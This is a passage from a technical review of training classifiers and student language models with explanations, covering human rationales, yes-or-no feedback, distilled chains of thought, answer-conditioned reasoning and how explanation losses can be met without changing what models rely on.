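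Hundal and colleagues compared networks guided by outlines with networks guided by regions from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used six networks on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers. The overlap between the heatmap and the object ranged from 34% to 81% with outlines, but never exceeded 13% with CLIP's regions.

This large difference had almost no effect on classification. Outlines gave higher accuracy in nine of the 18 comparisons, and CLIP's regions matched or beat them in the other nine. Training with outlines beat training without guidance in 16 of 18, so guidance seems to help, but the accuracy of the regions may matter little. Similarly, in visual question answering, random marks raised accuracy as much as human ones.

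In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues guided a network with masks from Segment Anything, a general program for outlining objects. These masks sometimes covered the background instead of the animal. For comparison, they also used the brightness of each pixel as a mask, although brightness doesn't indicate which parts of a picture matter. Finally, they trained a second network to find regions from which the classifier can predict the right label, but without which it has little confidence.

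The table averages their accuracy figures over eight sets of photographs.

| Guidance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| Segment Anything masks | 82.1% |
| Pixel brightness | 82.4% |
| Masks learned for the task | 84.2% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the two fixed masks improved on training without guidance. The accuracy figures don't support that, since Segment Anything lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets and also did worse than the brightness mask on six. The learned masks did better, but they depend on the classifier, so if it recognises cows by the grass behind them, the second network can learn to mark the grass.

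### Yes-or-no feedback

People can also judge a network's heatmap instead of drawing their own marks. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, first trained an ordinary classifier and made a heatmap for each training image. They then asked two people, for example, whether the highlight was mainly on the bird, and used the answer only if both agreed.

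For an image with old heatmap values sᵢ and new values s′ᵢ, the losses for the two answers are

$$L_{\text{yes}} = \sum_i s'_i\,(1-s_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{no}} = \sum_i s'_i\,s_i$$

A yes encourages the network to keep its saliency on the same pixels, and a no encourages it to shift to others. If a pixel had an old value of 0.9, each unit of new saliency there adds 0.1 to the penalty after a yes and 0.9 after a no.

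Lee and colleagues tested this on two datasets with deliberate shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds in the training set appear against water. In the other dataset, most smiling people have black hair and most people who aren't smiling are blond. The table gives the network's accuracy on whichever combination of class and shortcut it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Guidance | Birds | Smiles |
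|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty, with detailed masks | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| Bounding boxes | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 72.3% | 83.3% |

The boxes worked well for birds but barely helped with smiles. Lee and colleagues explain that a rectangle around the eyes and mouth also includes the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls, so the network could still use hair colour inside the box.

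The shape of the box can't be the whole reason, because masks that covered only the eyes and mouth also did badly. Lee and colleagues think that binary marks are a poor match for continuous heatmaps. Their question about faces may also have mattered. They asked whether people could tell from the highlighted area if the person was smiling, which tests whether the evidence is enough for the decision. Masks placed over the eyes and mouth by a general rule aren't checked this way on individual images.

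They also tried RES on these datasets, but it hadn't finished one training step after three hours, and the smile dataset needed 2,205.

The yes answers helped more than the no answers. On the bird images, accuracy for the worst group was 67.4% with only the yes answers and 46.6% with only the no answers. A no answer rules out one part of the image but doesn't identify which of the other parts matters. Just 500 answers, covering about a tenth of the training images, were enough to reach nearly 70%.

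Approving a heatmap can also preserve its omissions. If the old heatmap covered only a bird's head, people would probably approve it, and the loss would then discourage the network from using the wings or feet.

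## Explanations written by language models

Even yes-or-no feedback needs a person to look at every example, but a language model can annotate a whole dataset on its own. Unlike a word list, it can also take the rest of the sentence into account. Some developers have a language model highlight the words that justify each label, which produces an ordinary rationale. Others have it write out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought) and train a smaller model to produce similar reasoning before each answer.

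### Highlights calibrated on human marks

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, used a language model to highlight words in film reviews from SST and in ungrammatical sentences from a dataset called CoLA. The procedure had three stages:

- Four language models highlighted posts from HateXplain, and Mihaila compared their choices with the human marks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest.
- For each new dataset, Mihaila prepared 30 examples with human marks, tried seven prompts and kept the one whose highlights agreed best with people's.
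- The language model then predicted a label for each training sentence and highlighted the words that supported it. Mihaila discarded every sentence for which the predicted label was wrong and spot-checked the rest.

This left 5,971 training sentences from SST and 2,426 from CoLA. On SST, the language model's highlights had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77. People marked about three words per sentence, so on average the model would find 2.3 of those and add 1.7 that people had not chosen. It did better on CoLA, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.92, probably because a grammatical error is easier to locate than a sentiment. These scores may be slightly too high because Mihaila also used them to choose the prompts.

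The label-agreement filter checks the language model's label but not its highlights. If the model correctly labelled the "Painful" review as positive but highlighted only "Painful" and "riveting", the sentence would still pass. The filter also removes sentences that the model mislabelled, which may include many with conflicting clues.

Mihaila used the highlights in the two machine-marked datasets to train a small separate network, not in an explanation loss. The network predicts, from the attention weights of a fixed BERT classifier, which words people would mark. It reached an F1 of 0.473 against the human marks in HateXplain, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 standard attribution methods. The machine highlights therefore carry some information about human judgement that transfers to a new task, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would make a classifier more accurate.

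### How a student learns to write reasoning

Distillation is training one model on another model's output. A larger model, the teacher, writes reasoning and an answer for each question. Developers join the reasoning and answer into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, to predict each token from the question and the tokens before it.

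Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model this way to predict whether Chinese workers without a regular employer join a pension scheme, and which one. For one example, their loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the next token. Every token has the same weight. With 300 tokens of reasoning and a one-token answer, the answer supplies one of 301 terms, and a decisive step counts no more than a polite phrase of the same length.

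Tokens with equal weights still affect training by different amounts because, as with class labels, a token's effect shrinks as its predicted probability approaches 1. A filler word that the student already predicts with high probability has almost no effect, while a false claim to which it assigns low probability has a strong one. Training therefore changes the student most where its predictions differ most from the teacher's text, even when the student is right. Base Loss similarly has the most effect on the marked word with the least salience.

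### What a correct answer doesn't check

The usual quality control is to keep only explanations that end in the right answer. Like selective supervision, this treats a right answer as evidence of a good explanation. But a teacher model can reach the right answer by luck or despite a mistake in its explanation.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, examined this in misinformation detection, where the model labels a claim as real or fake. The teachers' explanations typically had more than ten steps. For each step l, Wang and colleagues measured how much a student model's log-probability for the predicted label ŷ fell when they deleted that step from the explanation E:

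$$\Delta_l = \log P(\hat y \mid x, E) - \log P(\hat y \mid x, E \setminus \{e_l\})$$

A positive value means the step supported the prediction. In explanations that ended in the right answer, 42.85% of the steps had a negative value.

Most of the values behind that figure were close to zero. If the steps had no real effect and the values were random noise, about half would be negative. The share was also nearly the same, at 41.55%, in explanations that ended in the wrong answer. The result is better evidence that many steps contribute little than that two fifths of them do harm.

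These steps resemble the unhelpful marked words that cause indiscrimination, since the loss treats them like the steps that matter. An explanation can also leave out a necessary step, which resembles insufficiency. The comparison breaks down in several ways:

- A highlight can only point to words in the text, but a written step can add a claim of its own, and that claim can be false. Neither insufficiency nor indiscrimination describes this fault.
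- Base Loss takes salience away from unmarked words. The loss for written reasoning teaches the student not to mention evidence that the teacher left out, but doesn't directly stop the student from using it.
- A classifier trained on highlights outputs only a label. A student trained on reasoning writes its own before each answer, so its mistakes can mislead it.
- Highlights have no order, whereas the order of the steps in an explanation can affect what the student learns.

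### Reasoning written after seeing the answer

When a teacher model can't solve a problem, developers often show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. The method became widely known through STaR, a training procedure from 2022. The resulting explanations always pass a correctness filter.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how showing a model the answer before it writes an explanation affects training on those explanations. They had Qwen3-8B solve maths problems in two ways, once with only the problem and once with the answer as well and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only explanations with the right final answer, and only for the 935 problems where both methods had produced one. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, one on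 each set of explanations.

| Test | Student trained on blind reasoning | Student trained on answer-conditioned reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition maths | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME, olympiad-level maths | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 37.6% | 40.2% |

The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on blind reasoning made almost no difference, while training on answer-conditioned reasoning lowered the score by 16 points. The drop was zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems and about 20 points on the hardest two levels. The answer-conditioned explanations were shorter, but when Lee and colleagues cut the blind ones to the same length, the student still scored 95.0%.

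The student trained on answer-conditioned reasoning was less accurate partly because it did not always finish. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems where both gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Its training explanations were short because the answer was already known, but on the test it wrote longer explanations than the other student and often failed to reach a conclusion.

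Lee and colleagues call the problem answer leakage. It differs from label leakage in human rationales because the student learns a way of writing from the explanations and never receives one as input at test time. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned explanations, compared with 26.6% of the blind ones. A student trained only on explanations with an early answer scored 64.2%, while one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Students trained on blind explanations of the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difference was not due to the problems.

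Most of the harm came from the instruction, as the next table shows. All four prompts included the answer.

| Instruction to the teacher | MATH-500 accuracy | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reason towards the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution first and state the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral instruction, "final-check" version | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction, "out-of-band" version | 94.3% | 0.7 |

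The loss also varied from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models that learned from their own explanations. Some models stated the answer early in their explanations much more often when the prompt included it, and these models had larger losses (r = 0.96). Developers can measure this increase in a small sample of explanations before training.

### Developers who still regenerate failures

Two months after Lee and colleagues' study, Li and colleagues published a pension model that used answer-conditioned explanations. Their teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted the wrong choice for 1,483 of 13,322 workers (11.1%). For those workers, they gave the teacher the true choice and had it write a new explanation.

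Li and colleagues also trained a version without the regenerated explanations. Its combined F1 score was 0.9352 on the original survey, compared with 0.9316 for the full model. On four other surveys it averaged 0.7378, compared with 0.7549. Neither difference was significant. They describe this version as using "label supervision", so it may have lacked the other explanations too, which would make the comparison a poor test of regeneration alone.

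Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, compared ways of explaining difficult multiple-choice questions. Student models did worse when the teacher model explained the correct answer to every question than when it had to answer the questions itself.

Goncharov and colleagues got better results when they repaired only the failed explanations. They gave the teacher its own unsuccessful reasoning and had it continue until it reached the correct option. Average accuracy over three students was 52.49%, compared with 51.61% when they left the wrong explanations in the training data. With a shorter limit on the student's reasoning, however, the repaired version scored slightly lower (52.65% against 52.78%), so the benefit is doubtful. They also tried discarding the failures, but chose the repaired explanations for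 their main method.

These mild results are consistent with the large loss in mathematics, where every explanation in one training set was answer-conditioned. When Lee and colleagues used such explanations only for problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, the explanations made up 45.8% of the data and reduced accuracy by 4.0 points. With another model, they made up 27.6% and reduced accuracy by 1.5 points. The failed problems may also have taught the student something new, which would offset part of the harm.

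The type of task may also matter, since a worker's pension choice needs less derivation than an olympiad problem. The students in Lee and colleagues' study had trained on maths explanations, so their multiple-choice results show only that bad maths training did not spread to multiple-choice questions. The results don't show what happens when the multiple-choice explanations themselves are answer-conditioned, so they don't establish that regeneration is safe for classification.

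### More correct answers and more faulty steps

Final answers can also improve while the reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions with explanations from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They sampled 64 answers to each test question and took the most common one. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

They then took one explanation per question from before training and one from after, split each into steps and had another language model check the steps for factual errors. The share of faulty steps rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. On the 784 questions for which both explanations ended in the right answer, it rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, and a filter that checks only the final answer would have kept all of those explanations.

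In one example, both versions chose the right answer, but the trained model confused a reduced ability to dilute urine with a reduced ability to concentrate it. Two clinicians independently checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found an increase of about 13 percentage points. When language models were the judges, the increase ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points, depending on the model and prompt.

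Only 17.3% of the teacher's steps on the test questions were faulty, a lower rate than the student's before training, so the student did not simply copy the teacher's errors. The student's error rate rose most, from 31.1% to 61.8%, in steps that proposed or compared diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. If so, cleaner teaching material would not be enough to solve the problem.

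Of the 20,356 explanations, 870 (4.3%) were answer-conditioned, meaning that the teacher had seen the answer when it wrote them. When Jiang and colleagues removed them and retrained the student, the increase in faulty steps on 500 questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. These explanations therefore accounted for about a quarter of the increase. The student did not seem to settle on its answer earlier than the original model, though. Before it wrote any reasoning, its average confidence in that answer was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original model.

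Accuracy could still rise without every step being true, because the right option was often already close to winning the vote. Training corrected the majority answer on 159 questions and made it wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option had been the original model's second most common answer, so a modest shift in votes was enough.

The pattern varied with the task and the student model. On school science questions, the share of faulty steps barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On the medical exam, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a weaker student, rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its share of faulty steps fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Larger Qwen students also got worse, but by less than Qwen3-8B did.

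### When reasoning lowers accuracy

For many ordinary classification tasks, the student model may do better when trained without explanations. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested 18 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B as the student. They trained one student on answers alone and another on answers and explanations written by GPT-3.5, keeping only the explanations with correct answers.

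Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four maths datasets and helped on two sets of science questions. It lowered accuracy on 11 of the other 12 tasks, which included sentiment, topic and paraphrase classification.

The cause was the content of the explanations, not the extra text. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with meaningless sequences of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training. They also examined 100 questions that only the answer-trained student got right. The explanation-trained student's reasoning was illogical in 57, only restated the question in 23, and missed the point in 18. For example, a news story about a computer company postponing a conference belonged under technology, but the reasoning focused on the business decision. That error resembles a NoIR, because a business decision is a good clue in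 other stories.

The gains were larger on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line that relates the change in accuracy to A, the accuracy of the student trained on answers alone. They print a plus sign before the second term, which would predict a gain of 140 points when A is 90%. Their results show the opposite slope, so the intended formula is presumably

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.673 - 0.803\,A$$

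This formula predicts a gain of about 27 points when A is 50%, no change when A is about 84%, and a loss of 5 points when A is 90%. It is only a rough guide, because A is also part of the change it predicts, and a student with low accuracy has more room to improve.

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence. After sorting N predictions into ten groups B_m by confidence, they calculated

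$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Fine-tuning on answers alone made the student badly overconfident, and adding explanations reduced its calibration error on 12 of the 18 tasks. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has an error of 0.2. On the five tasks where explanations helped most, the average error was 0.059 with them and 0.506 without.

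Accuracy and calibration improved together, with a correlation of 0.97. This is partly arithmetic, because when a model is almost always certain, its calibration error is close to its share of wrong answers, so higher accuracy reduces calibration error. Explanations are therefore less promising for improving calibration on easy tasks, where accuracy tends to fall.

The student model is from 2023, so the break-even point may differ for newer models. Explanations from two stronger teachers, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, still lowered accuracy on some tasks.

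### Filtering by necessity and sufficiency

Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter filter than checking whether an explanation reaches the right answer. They generated three explanations for each of 316,000 claims, kept the 598,000 explanations that ended in the right label, and then selected 200,000 of those by scoring their steps.

Half of the score comes from the explanation itself. The necessity part, s_nec, is the average contribution Δ (or zero if that is negative), multiplied by the share of steps that don't have a negative contribution. The sufficiency part, s_suf, is the change in log-probability when the model receives only the three most helpful steps. The combined score is

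$$\phi_s = s_{\text{nec}}\,(1 - s_{\text{suf}})$$

Suppose five steps contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The average is 0.14 and one step in five is negative, so s_nec is 0.112. If the best three steps support the label as well as the full explanation does, s_suf is 0 and the score is 0.112. If removing the other two steps lowers the log-probability by 0.5, the score rises to 0.168. Despite its name, the sufficiency part therefore rewards explanations in which three steps are not enough. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage padding, but the formula also penalises an explanation that adds a harmless fourth step to three strong ones that are already enough.

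The other half compares the K explanations of the same claim. Wang and colleagues group similar steps into perspectives, such as checking the source, and score each perspective m by

$$\phi(v_m) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_{m,k}}\right)$$

where the sum covers the explanations that include it. They add up the scores of all the perspectives in an explanation, intending to favour those with many useful ones. But every term is negative, so each added perspective lowers the total, and the printed formula favours short explanations.

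The table gives accuracy averaged over four test sets for students with 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training data | Examples | 4B student | 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations selected by their steps | 200,000 | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| All explanations with the right answer | 598,000 | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Right answer, one teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 202,000 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Labels only | 316,000 | 58.3% | 52.2% |

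Students trained on the filtered data beat those trained on the full set on every test, with a third as many examples. This comparison is a fairer measure of the filter than the headline gain of about 23%, which is relative to untrained students. However, students trained on one teacher's explanations also beat those trained on the full set, so part of the advantage may come from using fewer examples. Training on a random 200,000 examples from the same pool, or on the 200,000 shortest, would have shown how much the scores contributed.

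The 4B student trained only on labels scored 40.5% on one test set, where always answering "real" would score 66.7%. It must have learned something from the training labels that was misleading on the test data, so its low score doesn't show that reasoning is essential for this task.

Brevity probably helps here. Wang and colleagues found that a stronger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, checked claims from more angles and called too many of them fake, perhaps because a single doubtful step could change the verdict. The 4B student trained on that model's explanations averaged only 66.2% accuracy.

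### Weighting examples and tokens

Developers can also keep all the explanations and train on some more often. Goncharov and colleagues choose questions that the student is unsure about but larger models are not. They measure uncertainty by the entropy H of the first answer token, which is zero when the model is certain and rises as it spreads probability over more options. The sampling weight is

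$$w(x) = \max\big(H_{\text{student}}(x) - H_{\text{larger}}(x),\; 0\big)$$

A question with entropies of 0.12 for the student and 0.02 for the larger models has a weight of 0.10, ten times the weight of a question with entropies of 0.05 and 0.04. The student's entropies are updated before each round of training, so a question's weight falls as the student becomes more certain. Each round uses 1,024 sampled explanations, plus 256 of the same questions with only the one-token answer.

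| Training method | Short answers added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's reasoning, including errors | no | 51.61% |
| Teacher's reasoning, with failures repaired | no | 52.49% |
| Repaired reasoning, random sampling | yes | 55.08% |
| Repaired reasoning, weighted sampling | yes | 57.15% |

More than half of the improvement over repaired reasoning came with the short answers and random sampling, and weighting added about two points. The weights depend only on the question, so they don't make a poor explanation less likely to enter the training data.

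The short answers are a crude form of token weighting, which applies a separate weight wₜ to each token:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss. Explanations in Goncharov and colleagues' data average about 2,400 tokens, so the final answer has very little effect on the total loss. An example containing only the answer lets the student learn from that token without the rest of the explanation. Adding these examples increased the number of training tokens by less than 0.01%.

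An ideal weighting would reduce the influence of harmful tokens as well as increase that of useful ones. Lee and colleagues showed that a small part of the text can cause much of the harm. They took the 438 answer-conditioned explanations that stated the answer early and deleted the line where it first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, closing 83% of the gap to blind reasoning on the same problems.

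Giving that line a weight of zero might not work as well as deleting it. The student would no longer learn to write the line, but would still receive it as context for every later step, and could learn to write reasoning that depends on an answer it hasn't yet found.

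## Whether the model comes to rely on the labelled evidence

A language model can write reasoning steps that have little effect on its answer. Similarly, training a classifier with an explanation loss can make its attributions match the rationale while its decisions still depend on the same words as before.

In a second kind of over-fitting, training lowers the explanation loss by changing only the attributions, not the evidence the model relies on. Researchers call this gaming or hacking the loss. In the first kind, the model does follow the marks, so it copies their errors.

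The explanation loss measures plausibility, which is how closely a model's attributions match the rationale. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Suppose a classifier recognises shoes by a coloured square in the corner of the picture. A heatmap that highlights the square is faithful but implausible. If training moves the heatmap to the shoe while the classifier still uses the square, the heatmap becomes plausible but unfaithful.

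### How attributions can change on their own

In each layer of a transformer, every word's position takes in information from other positions, in proportions set by the attention weights. By the top layer, the position for "riveting" may mostly hold information about other words.

Suppose in a lower layer, the "riveting" position gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to "but", while the "but" position attends only to itself. In the top layer, the model gives 90% of its attention to the "riveting" position and 10% to "but". The top layer alone suggests that the model relies almost entirely on the marked word, "riveting".

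A method called attention rollout combines the attention weights A from all L layers:

$$R = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_2 \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

The identity matrix I represents the information that passes through a layer unchanged. In the example, rollout splits the credit for what the top layer takes from the two positions much more evenly, 54% to "riveting" and 46% to "but". A loss on top-layer attention would be near its minimum, but a loss on rollout would not.

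A loss on gradients can fail too, because a feature that matters can have a gradient near zero. For example, a pixel's gradient might be zero at values of 0 and 1, while the model's output rises steeply in between.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a network on data with two features, one of which was a shortcut. They penalised the gradient for the shortcut, and it fell almost to zero at every training point, but the network's decisions still varied with the shortcut's value. They could stop this only by also strongly penalising large parameters, which smooths the whole function and can reduce accuracy.

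### Sentiment classifiers checked with other methods

Researchers can detect gaming by training with one attribution method and checking the result with others. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz did this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024). They trained BigBird-Base, the transformer that Joshi and colleagues had used, on the film-review sentences in SST, with 15 random seeds for each version.

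One of their checks used DecompX, an attribution method that follows each word's contribution through every part of the network and can include the final classifier. It was among the best methods in their own tests of faithfulness. They measured agreement with the rationales as the percentage chance that a random marked word has a higher attribution than a random unmarked one, so random attributions would score 50.

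The table shows this score for three attribution methods. It also gives F1 on SST's test sentences and average F1 on reviews from four other sources. "Joint" means the usual sum of two losses, and "forced" means that the explanation loss had to stay below a strict limit.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX with classifier | SST F1 | Other sources, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
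| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Attention, forced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, forced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

Joint training on top-layer attention more than doubled that attention's agreement with the rationales, but had no effect on DecompX's. When Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer separately, only the top one agreed more with the rationales than before. They concluded that the model had met the training objective in the top layer while lower layers continued to mix in information from unmarked words. Kamp and colleagues also guided only the last layer's attention, so the same problem may be one reason for their mixed results.

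Joint training on rollout hardly changed even rollout's own score. Rollout depends on every layer, so it is harder to change without changing how the model classifies. The researchers also chose λ by the classification loss, which favours settings where the explanation loss has little influence.

### Forcing the model to use the marks

To find out what happens when the explanation loss really is low, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the sum of two losses with a constraint:

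$$\min L_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_a \le b$$

They set the limit b close to the lowest value the model had reached when they trained it on the explanation loss alone.

With rollout, this raised agreement for every attribution method tested, so the model probably did rely more on the marked words. But it also lowered F1 on all five sources, including a drop from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST. Gradient times input, which also draws on the whole network, did even more damage, lowering F1 on long film reviews from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points across runs.

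With top-layer attention, the strict limit had no such effect. F1 on SST stayed at its usual level, and DecompX still showed no increase in reliance on the marked words. So a stricter loss doesn't prevent gaming if the attribution method covers only part of the network.

The drop in F1 doesn't prove that relying on good evidence makes a classifier worse. The SST marks came from a rule applied to people's ratings of phrases, and the target for rollout gave every marked word an equal share. A classifier that relies on the marked words as this target requires takes on both faults of the marks, insufficiency and indiscrimination. A classifier that games the target can avoid the harm from bad marks because it doesn't use them. Ferreira and colleagues did not vary the quality of the marks, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop came from the marks and how much from the strict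 limit.

### Benefits that remain

Joint training on attention improved average F1 on all four other sources, even though the model was probably lowering the loss without learning what the loss was meant to teach. The results also varied less between runs.

| Test data | F1, no rationales | F1, attention guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 93.1 ± 2.4 |
| Yelp | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 95.1 ± 0.4 |
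| IMDB film reviews | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |

The figures after the plus-or-minus signs are standard deviations across the 15 runs. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the average gain to fewer runs generalising badly. This matters to a developer who trains a single model and has no out-of-domain data to test it on. Choosing the best of several runs would be hard, because neither F1 on SST nor agreement with the rationales predicted which runs did well on other sources.

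The gains are small, and only the one on Yelp is more than twice its standard error. The larger gain that Joshi and colleagues found on long film reviews came from only three runs. Without guidance, the standard deviation was over 4 points, so an average of three runs can easily be misleading. Ferreira and colleagues did not train on shuffled marks, so the steadier results could also come from adding any extra penalty.

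The evidence that models change their behaviour is better when the marks identify a known shortcut. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* repeats Ross and colleagues' experiment with misleading squares on handwritten digits. Their penalty again restored accuracy, from 78.9% to 98.8%. Attribution on the square fell from 23.1% to zero when measured with the gradient method used in training. It also fell when measured with two other methods, from 38.7% to 13.3% with Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME.

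That task was easy in one respect, because the digit was all the evidence the network needed. On photographs of skin lesions, the same penalty halved the gradient attribution on coloured patches, while accuracy stayed at about 88%. The researchers suspected that these images contained other shortcuts, such as dark corners.

### Three kinds of planted shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset with controlled shortcuts. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and included one of three misleading clues about the item's class: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The clue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images and was random in one of the test sets.

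They compared two ways to use an exact outline of each item. The first trains the network on altered images:

- Sufficiency requires the network to classify the item correctly when the rest of the image is blank.
- Uncertainty requires it to spread its prediction evenly over the classes when the item is hidden.

The second constrains the attributions. In the notation for words, where M is the combined salience of the k marked parts, the two losses are

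$$L_{\text{invariance}} = 1 - M \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{alignment}} = 1 - \frac{M}{\sqrt{k}\,\lVert \mathbf{s}\rVert_2}$$

Invariance is Rao and colleagues' Energy loss plus a constant, so it does not constrain how salience is distributed inside the outline. Alignment reaches zero only when the salience is spread evenly over the item.

Sufficiency helped most on images with random clues, with average gains of up to 4.8 points, compared with at most 1.6 for the attribution losses. The attribution losses raised plausibility far more, but the increase carried over mainly to other gradient-based methods. It was weaker and less consistent with methods that hide parts of the image, including LIME.

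Sufficiency worked best against patches and strongly misleading backgrounds, because blanking out everything but the item removes them completely. It helped less with tints, which also colour the item.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance directly, by testing the networks on images with only the item or only the shortcut. Sufficiency produced the clearest shift towards the item, but the test somewhat favours this method because it trains networks on the same kind of item-only image. Sufficiency's higher accuracy on complete images with random clues is stronger evidence of reliance on the item.

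The researchers scored faithfulness by altering pixels in order of attribution and checking how soon the prediction changed. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the item, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods they used. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a model uses the right evidence, because a heatmap that highlights a shortcut is accurate if the model uses that shortcut. An unguided network can therefore score well on this test.

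### Perturbing what should not matter

Heo and colleagues also train on altered inputs, but they change only the features that someone has marked as irrelevant. With mᵢ = 1 for each irrelevant feature, they minimise

$$L_c(\mathbf{x}, y) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} L_c(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}\odot\mathbf{m},\; y)$$

The program searches for the change ε, within a limit κ, that maximizes the classification loss. It then trains the network to give the correct label anyway. The loss contains no attributions, so the network can't lower it by changing them.

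For a simplified model with two features, they prove that changing the irrelevant one by δ changes the output by no more than

$$2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max}\,f_{\max}$$

Here δ_max is the largest possible change in that feature and f_max is the largest output. r is high when the function can vary sharply. C is the greatest distance between any value of the irrelevant feature and the nearest value for which the model has a low loss, so it measures the gaps in training. A gradient penalty is effective away from the training examples only if r is small, which requires smoothing the whole function. Perturbation can reduce C instead.

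This becomes difficult when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D of them each reveal the label exactly during training, and the one relevant feature reveals it with a noise variance of 1/K. If developers add random noise to the irrelevant features, a linear model gives the relevant one a weight of

$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K + D}$$

With K = 10, this weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and about 0.01 for 1,000. The noise in individual features cancels out when the model averages them, so the model can still use the shortcut.

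The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group of images. In the first dataset, half of each image was a decoy that revealed the label in training.

| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
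| Worst-case changes and the penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

On all three datasets, searching for the worst change worked better than adding random noise. Combining the search with the gradient penalty helped most with the decoys, where the many misleading pixels make the search difficult and the penalty can suppress what the search misses.

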